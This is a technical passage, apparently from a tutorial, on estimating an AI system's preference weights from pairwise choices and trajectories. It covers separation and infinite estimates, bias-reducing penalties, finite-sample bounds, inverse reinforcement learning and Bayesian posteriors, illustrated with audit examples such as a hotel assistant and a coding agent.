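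*Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) shows how misleading maximum likelihood output can be. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. A standard routine estimated the 76ers' strength relative to the San Antonio Spurs as −19.24, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. Taken at face value, these numbers provide no evidence of a difference between the teams, although the Spurs had won 13 of their 17 games.

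Ten cautious answers out of ten still give a lower limit for θ, though not an upper one. If the true probability of a cautious answer were below 74%, such a run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that θ is above 1.05.

With several features, the estimate can be infinite even if no single feature predicts every choice. Suppose that the hotel assistant accepts a sea view for €10, €20 and €30 extra but refuses it for €60, €70 and €90. It has chosen the view three times and the cheaper room three times, so neither feature alone predicts every choice. But a view worth €50 would explain all six choices without any noise. If the weights have that ratio, doubling both always raises the likelihood, so no finite weights maximise it. As with a noiseless assistant, the judgements show only that the view is worth between €30 and €60.

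Let zᵢ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one in judgement i. Statisticians call the judgements completely separated if some direction v makes v·zᵢ positive for every i. In quasi-complete separation, v·zᵢ is zero for some judgements and positive for the rest. Kosmidis and Firth cite a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that the maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite component in exactly these two cases.

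Quasi-complete separation is easy to miss because most of the fit looks normal. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, all but one of the comparisons vary one feature. The remaining comparison provides the only evidence about a second feature, whose true weight is −1. The choice in that comparison goes against the true weight 27% of the time. When it does, the second feature's estimated weight is positive, no matter how many comparisons vary the first feature. The estimate would be infinite if Zhu and colleagues did not cap the size of the weights.

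More features make separation more likely. If 33 comparisons have linearly independent feature differences, 33 weights can fit any set of answers perfectly. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem implies that, with 66 comparisons in general position and coin-flip answers, separation still occurs half the time. Separation is more common when the system has strong preferences.

An auditor can test for separation with a linear program before fitting a model. For models in which every option has its own weight, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a simpler test based on graph theory. The auditor draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The estimates are all finite only if every option can be reached from every other by following arrows. This condition fails if one option always wins.

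### Bias away from zero

Even finite estimates tend to be too large in small samples. With ten judgements, seven cautious answers give an estimate of 0.85. Eight would raise it by 0.54, but six would lower it by only 0.44, so chance errors in the two directions don't cancel. For a single weight of this kind, the bias is roughly (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)). In the running example that is about 0.01, which is negligible beside the standard error of 0.218. With only ten judgements it would be about 0.1.

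With several features, the bias points roughly along the weight vector, according to earlier work that Kosmidis and Firth cite. It therefore inflates all the weights by a similar factor, so ratios such as the price of a view are less biased than the weights. But larger weights also imply less noise in the system's choices, so the auditor will predict those choices with too much confidence.

### Penalties

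The usual remedy is to subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The ridge penalty is (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂² + …) and has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on zero. With λ = 1, the estimate in the running example falls only from 0.85 to 0.81. For ten cautious answers out of ten, it falls from infinity to 1.63. With λ = 0.1, the same ten answers give 3.36, so the estimate depends heavily on the auditor's choice of λ.

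Truong and Koyejo choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the data with several values of λ and keep the value that best predicts the rest. This is sensible in general but fails when a penalty is most needed. If all ten answers are cautious, every held-out answer is cautious too, so the smallest λ tried always predicts best.

The ridge penalty also depends on the units of the features. Measuring price in euros instead of hundreds of euros makes its weight a hundred times smaller, and the penalty then barely affects it. A ridge fit can also mislead because it returns an answer even when the data cannot determine one. When the hotel comparisons fix only the sum of the weights at −1, the fit gives each weight a value of about −0.5, although the true weight on a view is 1.

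Firth's correction, which David Firth proposed in 1993, has no constant to tune. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. With a single weight and feature differences of 1, the extra term is ½ log(np(1 − p)). If k of n answers are cautious, setting the new gradient to zero gives

k + ½ − (n + 1)p = 0,

so the estimate is log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)). This is equivalent to adding half a cautious answer and half a direct one to the data. Ten out of ten gives log(10.5/0.5) = 3.04, and the running example gives 0.838, which removes almost exactly the bias of 0.01. If the true weight is 2.20, the corrected estimate from ten judgements averages 2.06 over many repetitions, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood has no finite average.

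Hamilton and Tawn explain that with more features, the correction still amounts to adding equal numbers of imaginary answers to both sides of each comparison, but comparisons with more influence on the fit get more of them. These total one judgement per weight, or 33 judgements for 33 weights. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the correction moves the fitted choice probabilities towards even odds, and that the corrected estimates are always finite if the design leaves no combination of weights undetermined.

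*Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021) says that auditors can then calculate standard errors and tests as usual, because the correction becomes negligible in large samples. The usual interval is less reliable in small samples. For ten out of ten, the interval around the corrected estimate runs from 0.07 to 6.02. No result from ten judgements can give a higher upper end, so if the true weight is 7, the interval will always miss it. Kosmidis and Firth note that any fixed design has such a limit. When all the answers agree, Firth's correction is a reasonable default, but an auditor should also report the lower limit of 1.05, because the estimate is finite only because of the penalty.

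### Information per judgement

With a feature difference of 1 and a choice probability of p, each judgement contributes p(1 − p) to the Fisher information, which is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. To get a standard error of 0.2, an auditor needs 100 independent judgements at even odds, about 280 at 90% and about 2,500 at 99%. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 moves the choice probability from 50% to 73%, which is easy to notice, but raising it from 4.6 to 5.6 only moves it from 99% to 99.6%. A near-certain choice therefore clearly shows the direction of the system's preference but gives very little information about its strength.

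Larger feature differences help up to a point, because each comparison contributes (Δφ)²p(1 − p). With a weight of −2 per €100, comparing rooms that differ only in price contributes 0.05 at a difference of €50, 0.10 at €100 and 0.07 at €200. The best difference is €120, at which the assistant picks the cheaper room 92% of the time. An auditor can do better by using a larger price difference and giving the more expensive room better features until the choice is close to even, as long as the weights on those features are also identifiable.

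Since the weights are unknown at the start, one approach is to choose each comparison based on the previous answers. Hamilton and Tawn tested this in simulations of 100 items, each compared 20 times. They used a random schedule and an adaptive one, borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, that paired items with similar numbers of wins. All four of the penalties they tried, including Firth's, greatly reduced the bias under the random schedule, but only one worked under the adaptive schedule. That penalty adds a tiny number of imaginary wins in both directions to every possible pair, even pairs that were never compared.

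Hamilton and Tawn note that the bias also inflates standard measures of reliability, which led one company that runs such assessments to make its scheduling less adaptive. Their simulations model people marking educational work. Mazeika and colleagues studied language models with a different choice model and selection rule, so the bias in their study may be larger or smaller. An auditor could measure the bias by running a simulation with known weights and the planned selection rule.

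### Trajectories and feature matching

Maximum likelihood extends to trajectories through maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In the simplest version, where actions have predictable results, the agent chooses a whole trajectory τ from all those available:

P(τ) = exp(θ·Φ(τ)) / Σ exp(θ·Φ(τ′)),

where Φ(τ) adds up the features over the steps of τ and the sum runs over every possible trajectory τ′. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the average observed Φ minus the average that the model predicts. At the peak the two averages are equal, which is the feature-matching condition.

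Suppose a coding agent can write zero, one or two tests before fixing a bug, and averages 1.5 tests over 20 runs. If the number of tests is the only feature, the probabilities are proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ), and the predicted average is 1.5 when θ = 0.83. The expected counts are then about 2.3 runs with no tests, 5.4 with one and 12.3 with two. Ten runs with one test and ten with two would give the same estimate, as would five with none and fifteen with two. The auditor should therefore compare the full distribution with the predictions, because matching the average does not show that the model fits.

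Separation can occur here too. If all 20 runs contain two tests, no finite θ predicts an average of 2, so the estimate is infinite.

Of all the distributions over the three routes with an average of 1.5, the fitted one has the greatest entropy, meaning it is as spread out as that average allows. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* that when the reward is linear, maximising the likelihood and maximising entropy subject to feature matching are two forms of the same problem. In that case, the likelihood also has no false peaks, as with pairwise choices. Their version of the likelihood scores each action given the situation in which the agent took it, so it also covers environments where actions have partly random results.

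The main difficulty is computing the predicted totals. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them is rarely feasible. Ziebart's method instead calculates how often the modelled agent would visit each state, but it must solve for the agent's behaviour again after every change to the weights. The 2022 algorithm saves time by alternating a single improvement to the modelled behaviour with a single update to the reward, based on one observed and one simulated trajectory. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on simulated robots, including in tests that reused the recovered reward in a changed environment. An auditor of a software agent would likewise need an environment where a modelled agent can run many times, which may require far more resources than collecting the original trajectories.

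## How many judgements are enough

A standard error is an approximation that improves with more judgements and can be badly wrong when there are few, as it is with ten unanimous answers. A finite-sample guarantee is a proven limit on the estimation error. At the auditor's actual number of judgements, n, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any true weights within some allowed range. Because it has to cover the worst case, it is usually wider than a limit based on the standard error.

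Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, is the simplest example. If n yes-or-no answers are independent, the observed share of yeses lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, n = 100 and δ = 0.05 give a distance of 0.136, so the true probability of a cautious answer is between 56% and 84%, and θ is between 0.26 and 1.63. The interval for θ based on the standard error was narrower, from 0.42 to 1.27. To estimate the probability to within five percentage points at the same δ, an auditor needs 738 independent judgements under Hoeffding's inequality, or about 385 under the usual normal approximation.

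### A bound for pairwise choices

With several weights, the auditor first has to decide how to measure the error. Zhu and colleagues use the matrix M of average products of feature differences, and measure the distance between the estimate θ̂ and the true weights θ as

‖θ̂ − θ‖_M = √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)).

This is the root-mean-square error in the predicted log-odds, taken over the comparisons in the evaluation. When the comparisons vary in every direction, their bound is

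‖θ̂ − θ‖_M ≤ (C/κ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of weights, C is a fixed number that the lemma leaves unspecified, and κ depends on how large the rewards may be.

The proof first shows that the gradient of the average log-likelihood is small at the true weights. In the running example, that gradient is 0.70 − p, where p is the true probability of caution, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its size to 0.136. The proof then shows that the likelihood is curved enough to keep the estimate close to the true weights. Suppose the auditor rules out values of θ beyond 2 in either direction. Then p(1 − p) is at least 0.105 throughout the allowed range, so the gradient changes by at least 0.105 per unit of θ. The gradient is zero at the estimate, so the estimate is at most 0.136/0.105 = 1.29 from the truth. With d weights, the gradient has d components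 that can each vary by chance, which is why d appears in the bound. The log(1/δ) term allows for unlucky samples.

The number κ is the smallest curvature that any allowed weights could produce. If R is the largest reward difference those weights allow, then κ = 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)), so 1/κ grows exponentially with R. (The printed lemma has R/2 in the exponent, but the proof in the appendix uses R, as the range of reward differences requires.) The table shows the results for ten weights, 1,000 judgements and δ = 0.05, taking C as 1.

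| Largest reward difference allowed | Most lopsided choice allowed | Bound on the error | Largest error possible | Judgements needed for a bound of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.1 | 4 | 29,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 6.5 | 8 | 1.0 million |
| 6 | 99.75% | 46 | 12 | 53 million |

The largest possible error is twice the largest reward difference, because the true and estimated differences can have opposite signs. In the last row the bound is above this maximum, so it excludes no possible error. With these values of d, n and δ, the bound becomes uninformative once R passes about 4.3, which corresponds to a choice probability of 98.7%, and language models often favour one option more strongly than that.

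Real estimates are usually much more accurate than this bound guarantees. If most choices are close to even, large-sample theory gives a typical error of about 0.2 for the same evaluation. Even if every choice were as lopsided as the last row allows, the theory would give an error of about 2, compared with the bound's 46. The bound is loose because its proof combines the noisiest gradient with the flattest curvature, although the lopsided choices that flatten the curvature also reduce the noise.

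The bound is more useful for showing how the number of judgements needed grows. Moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises it by 30%, doubling the number of weights raises it by 77%, and halving the error quadruples it.

### Guarantees for whole trajectories

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid the exponential factor by looking only at the curvature near the right weights. They study the feature-matching estimate for agents that act over many steps, and measure the squared error with H, the Hessian of the loss at those weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most a constant times

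d⋆ · log(1/δ)/n + b² · log²(1/δ)/(λ⋆n²),

where d⋆ is a quantity called the effective dimension, b limits the size of the feature totals, and λ⋆ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. They call this a fast rate because earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning shrank only as 1/√n. The bound for pairwise choices limits the error itself, so its square also shrinks as 1/n, and the two results differ in their constants more than in their rates.

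If we treat each answer in the running example as a one-step trajectory and set the unstated constant to 1, the formula bounds the error in θ at about 0.40. This is close to 1.96 standard errors, which is 0.43.

However, the theorem applies only above a minimum sample size, which grows in proportion to 1/λ⋆. With the same simplifications, the minimum is about 57 judgements in the running example and would be about 1,200 if the assistant were cautious 99% of the time. Lopsided choices therefore still increase the number of judgements needed, though by far less than in the pairwise bound. An auditor also can't calculate the minimum exactly, because λ⋆ depends on the weights that the evaluation is meant to find.

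The effective dimension, d⋆, compares the variation in the observed behaviour with the variation that the fitted model predicts. It is the trace of ΣH⁻¹, where Σ is the observed covariance of the feature totals across runs and H is the covariance the model predicts. For example, the coding agent averages 1.5 tests per run, and the fitted model predicts a variance of 0.48 in the number of tests. If the observed variance is also 0.48, d⋆ is 1, which is the number of weights in the model. If the agent instead writes no tests in a quarter of its runs and two in the rest, the average and the estimate stay the same, but the variance rises to 0.75 and d⋆ to 1.6. The auditor then needs 1.6 times as many runs to reach the same precision as if the model's prediction were correct. With 20 runs, the standard error is 0.40, compared with 0.32 when calculated from the predicted variance.

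Randomness in the environment can also raise d⋆ above the number of weights, because it adds variation to the feature totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximising the likelihood of the individual actions would avoid this increase when the model is correct. But with finite data, that method is equivalent to feature matching only if actions have predictable results. Otherwise, the likelihood can have local maxima that are not the global maximum, and it is not known whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible precision.

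In this theorem, n is the number of independent runs. Twenty runs of 50 steps each give n = 20, not 1,000, because steps within a run depend on each other. Longer runs can still help, since each informative choice adds to the curvature H.

The upper bound also holds when no weights in the assumed model reproduce the agent's behaviour. The estimate then approaches the weights whose predicted behaviour is closest to the agent's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With more runs, the estimate gets closer to these weights, but the model doesn't fit better. The pairwise bound isn't guaranteed to hold when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because its proof assumes that model is correct.

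Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error. For any estimation method, some true weights give a squared error of at least a constant times βd/n with probability at least one half, where β is the scale of the noise. This holds even if the auditor already knows that the true weights lie in a particular neighbourhood, however small, as long as n is large enough. When the model is correct and actions have predictable results, d⋆ equals βd, so the upper and lower bounds match apart from logarithmic factors. In that setting, a better estimator cannot change how the error shrinks with n without extra information, such as a trustworthy prior or a shorter list of features.

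### Comparisons the evaluation rarely made

The weighted error can be small even when the error is large on comparisons that the evaluation rarely or never made. For a new comparison with feature difference x, the error in the log-odds is at most the weighted error multiplied by √(xᵀM⁻¹x). When caution and length are correlated at 0.9, this multiplier is 1.03 if one option is one unit longer and one unit more cautious than the other, and 4.5 if it is one unit more cautious but one unit shorter. If the comparisons leave some direction completely undetermined, M has no inverse, and the error in predictions that depend on that direction has no limit.

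Zhu and colleagues give an example where this problem never goes away. The example has four options and true weights of −1 and 0.1, and a single comparison provides all the evidence about one feature.

| Option | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n judgements, one compares B with C and the rest compare A with B. The judgement between B and C favours the worse option 27% of the time. When it does and n is large, the capped estimate of the first weight is about 1.4, so A appears to be the best option. Someone who takes the option with the highest estimated reward then loses 1.0 compared with D. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although their printed proof argues for n above 500. For large n the expected loss is about 0.27.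 Yet at n = 1,000 the mistaken first weight adds less than 0.08 to the weighted error.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each option by the lowest reward that any weights within the error bound give it, rather than by the single best estimate. The decision-maker then takes the option with the highest score. A and B score badly because they depend on the first weight, which could be almost anything, while D depends only on the well-measured second weight. With this method, the loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

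Pessimism doesn't learn the first weight, though. It avoids options that depend on that weight, and would do so even if the true weight were +1 and A were the best option. The guarantee is useful only when the data cover the best option well. It also depends on the reference point, a chosen list of features against which the method scores options. The proof uses zeros, which are C's features. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common features in the data. In this example those are B's features, and C and D look risky when measured against B, so the pessimistic rule would always choose A or B.

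An auditor who wants to predict choices can use the same calculation to report a range for each prediction, without applying the decision rule. The auditor can also use the multiplier to choose the next comparison. Zhu and colleagues note that comparing the pairs with the largest xᵀM⁻¹x is a natural way to explore. Here, that means repeating the comparison of B with C, which would add far more information than another thousand comparisons of A with B.

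### Chains, stars and complete designs

The pattern of comparisons matters even when the options share no features and each has its own weight. Nihar Shah and colleagues analysed this case earlier, and the lemma of Zhu and colleagues extends their bound to arbitrary features. Suppose each option is a point and a line joins each pair that the auditor compares. If the resulting graph is connected, the comparisons determine the weights up to a constant added to all of them, but some connected designs can give much more precise estimates than others.

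Suppose an auditor has 900 judgements to spread over ten options of similar reward. In a chain, the auditor compares each option only with the next, 100 times per pair. The estimated difference in reward between neighbours then has a standard error of 0.2. The difference between the two ends is the sum of nine such estimates, so its standard error is 0.2 × √9 = 0.6. In a complete design, the auditor compares all 45 pairs 20 times each. Every difference then has a standard error of 0.2, because each pair gains indirect evidence through the other eight options. In a star, the auditor compares nine options with one baseline, 100 times each, and the difference between any two of those nine has a standard error of 0.28. With ten options, the standard error between the ends of the chain is three times that of the complete design. With 100 options, it is about ten times.

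These figures assume that all choices are close to even. If the ten options are instead spaced one unit of reward apart, the complete design uses many judgements on near-certain choices. Its standard error for the difference between the best and worst options is then 0.66, against 0.68 for a chain that runs in order of reward. A good design therefore compares each option with several others of similar reward. This requires either some prior knowledge of the order or an adaptive schedule, which introduces its own bias.

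### Decisions under uncertainty

Some judgements are informative because the system does not know all the facts. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies decisions that have a correct answer which the decision-maker cannot be sure of. For example, an assistant may have to decide whether to refuse a request that might be harmful. Let c be the loss from refusing a harmless request and 1 − c the loss from helping with a harmful one. The assistant minimises its expected loss by refusing whenever the probability of harm is at least c. If c is 0.2, it treats helping with a harmful request as four times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

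When every request is obviously harmful or obviously harmless, assistants with very different values of c behave identically. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions can determine c. When the harm of some requests is uncertain, c must lie between the highest probability of harm at which the assistant helped and the lowest at which it refused.

The number of decisions needed follows from a short argument. Suppose requests fall near the threshold with density at least q, so that a request has a chance of at least qε of landing within ε of c on a given side. The probability that m independent requests all miss that interval is at most (1 − qε)ᵐ, which is below exp(−qεm). Allowing δ/2 for each side gives

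m ≥ log(2/δ)/(qε).

If the probabilities of harm are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then q is 1, and 74 decisions determine c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many requests fall near the threshold, it takes 738. Halving the error doubles the number of decisions needed, but quadruples it when choices are noisy. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

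The faster rate assumes that the decision-maker has no noise and that the auditor knows the probability of harm for every request. A language model that sometimes answers the same request differently violates the first assumption, since there may be no threshold that fits all its decisions. The second assumption is harder to check, because an assistant that overestimates the danger of chemistry questions behaves like one that estimates the danger accurately but gives more weight to avoiding harm.

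Laidlaw and Russell deal with part of this problem. If the decision-maker ignores some of the evidence and the auditor knows which, the same formula holds with adjusted probabilities. If the auditor doesn't know which, c can still be identifiable under further conditions, but the number of decisions needed for their guarantee then grows as 1/ε². Despite these limits, the practical advice is to use the available judgements on close calls, which agrees with the earlier results on information per judgement.

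### Errors that more judgements do not remove

The auditor may also be unable to observe what the system was responding to. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies comparisons between trajectories whose true states are hidden. The learner uses an estimated model of the environment to infer the probability of each hidden state, then calculates the features from those probabilities, so errors in the model cause errors in the features.

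The bound on the weights has three parts. The first is the usual statistical error, which shrinks as 1/√n. The second comes from errors in the features, and the third from a penalty that the proof adds to keep the problem stable. With the penalty chosen in the proof, the last two parts are of order √ε, where ε limits the average error in the probabilities of the hidden states. If ε is 0.01, each is around 0.1 times constants that depend on the problem. More comparisons do not reduce these two parts, but a better model of the environment does. The bound also contains a factor like 1/κ that grows exponentially with the length of the trajectories. If each step can raise or lower the total reward by up to 1, this factor is nearly 500 million for ten-step trajectories.

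Zolnouri and Cayci prove only an upper bound, which does not show that the error must stop shrinking, but a simple example shows that it can. Suppose an assistant's log-odds of choosing the simpler of two answers are 2 when it takes the user for a beginner and −2 when it takes the user for an expert. The auditor has to guess which the assistant inferred, and guesses wrongly in 10% of conversations of each kind. The assistant then chooses the simpler answer in about 80% of the conversations that the auditor labels "beginner", so the estimated weight approaches 1.42 instead of 2. After 10,000 judgements, the standard error is about 0.025, and the usual confidence interval lies far below the true weight.

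The theory has a similar gap for rewards that are not linear in the weights, such as neural networks. When Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to these rewards, it gains a term that does not vanish as n grows. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this term.

### What each bound assumes about independence

The bounds count different things, and each assumes that the things it counts are independent.

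| Result | What n counts | Independence assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pairwise choices | Given the options, each choice is independent of the others |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Whole trajectories | Trajectories are independent draws from one distribution; steps within a trajectory may depend on each other |
| Laidlaw and Russell | Decisions | Cases are independent draws from one known distribution |
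| Zolnouri and Cayci | Comparisons of two trajectories | Comparisons are independent, and each choice depends only on the true feature difference |

Some sample sizes in this literature count things other than judgements. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that it is enough for the number of samples to grow roughly with the square of the number of states. But they assume that the agent's policy is already known and use the samples to estimate how the environment responds to actions, so an auditor cannot use their figure to decide how many choices to collect.

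For pairwise choices, the first step of the proof relies on independence so that chance errors cancel in the gradient. The curvature depends only on the options and the weights, so dependence between answers does not change it. In the running example, if the ten wordings of a template always produced the same answer, the 100 judgements would amount to ten. Hoeffding's inequality would then allow an error of 43 percentage points in the probability of caution instead of 14, and the auditor could not tell which way the assistant leans. The actual answers vary within most templates, so the effective number of judgements is somewhere between ten and 100. Other theorems allow for some kinds of dependence, but an auditor who uses any of the four above must first justify the value of n.

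## Bayesian estimation of reward weights

When there are few judgements, a Bayesian estimate can give a much narrower range than a worst-case bound, but some of that precision comes from the prior.

### From prior to posterior

Written out for n judgements, Bayes' rule is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × P(y₁ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and leaves out the rescaling.

Suppose that the auditor in the running example chooses the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as the prior. This puts 95% of the probability on weights between −1.96 and 1.96, so the auditor expects the assistant to be cautious between 12% and 88% of the time. After 70 cautious answers out of 100, the logarithm of the posterior is

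70 log p + 30 log(1 − p) − θ²/2,

plus a constant. Its slope, 70 − 100p − θ, is zero at θ = 0.81, which is the posterior's highest point, or mode. This is also the ridge estimate with λ = 1. The curvature at the mode is 100p(1 − p) + 1 = 22.3, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√22.3 = 0.21. About 95% of the posterior lies between 0.39 and 1.22. Of the total curvature, 21.3 comes from the judgements and only 1 from the prior, so the prior has little influence here.

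The prior has much more influence when all ten answers agree, lowering the estimate from infinity to 1.63, as the ridge penalty did. A flat prior, which treats all weights as equally plausible, would not help. The likelihood of ten cautious answers levels off at 1 as θ grows, so the area under the likelihood curve is infinite and the curve cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution.

Like maximum likelihood, this calculation treats every judgement as independent. If the auditor entered all 100 judgements twice, the standard deviation would fall from 0.21 to 0.15 although the auditor had learned nothing new. If the ten wordings of each template amounted to one answer, a fairer calculation would use seven cautious answers out of ten. The mode would then be 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and the probability that the assistant leans towards caution would drop from over 99.9%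 to about 86%. A prior on θ doesn't correct this, but hierarchical models and down-weighted likelihoods can, because they change how the calculation counts the judgements.

### Computing the posterior

A computer can evaluate the posterior for one weight at a few hundred points and add up the results. For 33 weights, a grid with 100 values per weight would have 10⁶⁶ points, so auditors use approximations.

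The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same mode and the same curvature at that mode. The figures of 0.81 and 0.21 come from this method and are accurate with 100 judgements. The approximation is less accurate when the posterior is skewed. For ten unanimous answers, it gives a 95% interval from 0.36 to 2.91, while the exact interval is 0.47 to 3.10. It puts too much probability on small weights and too little on large ones. It also misses any peaks other than the one it is fitted to.

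Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of weights that together follow the posterior. In its simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, the computer proposes a small random change to the current weight. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the posterior's height at the new weight divided by its height at the current one. In the running example, it would accept a move from 0.81 to 1.20 about 20% of the time. The rescaling constant cancels in this ratio, so the computer never needs to calculate it.

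Given enough time, draws from a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler reproduce the exact posterior, whatever its shape. Successive draws resemble each other, so 10,000 of them may describe the posterior no better than a few hundred independent ones. If the posterior has several peaks, the chain can also stay near one of them and make the uncertainty look too small. Starting several chains in different places often exposes this problem. For pairwise choices with a linear reward, a known noise level and a normal prior, the posterior has only one peak, so the problem mainly arises when inferring the rewards of agents that plan over many steps. Software usually reports an "effective sample size" for the draws, which measures how well the computer has explored the posterior, not how many independent judgements the auditor collected.

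Variational inference turns the calculation into an optimisation. The auditor picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the true posterior. This is fast even with thousands of weights. The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean and variance but assumes no correlations between them.

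A mean-field approximation can badly understate uncertainty in the weights. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that if the true posterior is normal, the best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). These variances are never larger than the true ones, and at least some are smaller unless the weights are uncorrelated. In the earlier evaluation with 400 judgements, caution and length were correlated at 0.9, and the correct standard error of each weight was 0.23. A mean-field fit would give 0.10, the standard error for uncorrelated features, because it does not capture the ridge in the likelihood.

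Margossian and Saul also show that a summary of the whole posterior can hide this error. If there are many weights and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the mean-field variances are only about half the true ones. Yet the error per weight in entropy, a measure of overall spread, shrinks to zero as the number of weights grows. In their tests on non-normal posteriors, the mean-field variances were too small on average, though not in every case.

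### Directions the judgements leave open

A proper prior always gives a posterior, even if the weights are not identifiable. In the hotel example where a view always came with a price difference of €100, the choices determined only the sum of the two weights. With a standard normal prior on each weight, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41, and this stays the same however many comparisons are observed. In any direction that doesn't affect the likelihood, the posterior reflects only what the prior implied.

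The mean-field approximation also hides this. Suppose the assistant chooses the view 27 times out of 100. The exact standard deviation of each weight is about 0.72, but the mean-field approximation gives 0.22. The mean-field standard deviation of the difference is 0.31, so the true difference of 3 seems to be almost ten standard deviations from the estimate of zero. More comparisons of the same kind make the approximate standard deviations even smaller, while the estimated difference remains zero.

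Changing the prior shows which combinations of weights the data leave undetermined. If the prior standard deviation is 2 for the weight on price and stays at 1 for the weight on the view, many comparisons lead to estimates of about −0.8 for price and −0.2 for the view, compared with −0.5 each under equal priors. The sum is −1 in both cases, so the judgements support the sum, but the split between the two weights comes from the prior.

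The same check shows when there are too few judgements. The table gives the posterior mode of θ under three normal priors centred on zero.

| Prior standard deviation | 70 cautious answers out of 100 | 10 cautious answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.65 |

An auditor who reports only the middle row for ten answers is mostly reporting a choice of prior. Comparing the posterior and prior standard deviations in each direction also helps, because a ratio near 1 means the auditor learned almost nothing about that direction from the judgements.

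Before collecting any answers, the auditor can simulate choices from the prior to check whether they are plausible. A prior that looks cautious for a single weight can imply extreme preferences when options differ on many features. For example, if the weights have independent standard normal priors and two options differ by 1 on each of 33 features, their log-odds have a standard deviation of 5.7, and about 42% of such choices would be more lopsided than 99 to 1. If that seems implausible, the prior on each weight should be narrower.

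Methods that avoid priors still need assumptions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) construct confidence intervals for linear rewards without a prior while also estimating how reliable each human judge is. To separate reliability from reward, they have to fix part of the reliability function in advance.

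### Rewards inferred from actions and from other rewards

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They argued that an agent's behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward. In their example, one action leads at random to any of three states, so an agent that keeps choosing it could be seeking any one of them. Because the posterior can then have several peaks, they recommend using its mean rather than its mode, which picks only one peak. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss when the true reward is uncertain.

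"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses a likelihood in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-term value. It treats the agent's actions as independent given the reward and the situation, because it assumes the agent follows a fixed policy. The paper suggests choosing a prior that suits the task. If most states probably have a reward near zero, a normal or Laplace distribution is suitable. If a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low or negative rewards, a distribution with peaks at both extremes fits better. For adventure games, the paper uses a prior under which similar states, such as two that differ only in whether a door is locked, are likely to have similar rewards.

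The method was practical only for small problems, because each proposed reward requires solving for how the agent should act, and a sampler may propose thousands. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoided this step in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* by using Bradley–Terry comparisons between whole trajectories. They first trained a neural network to produce features, then froze it and made the reward a linear function of those features. This let them calculate each trajectory's feature totals once and reuse them for every proposed reward, and they drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

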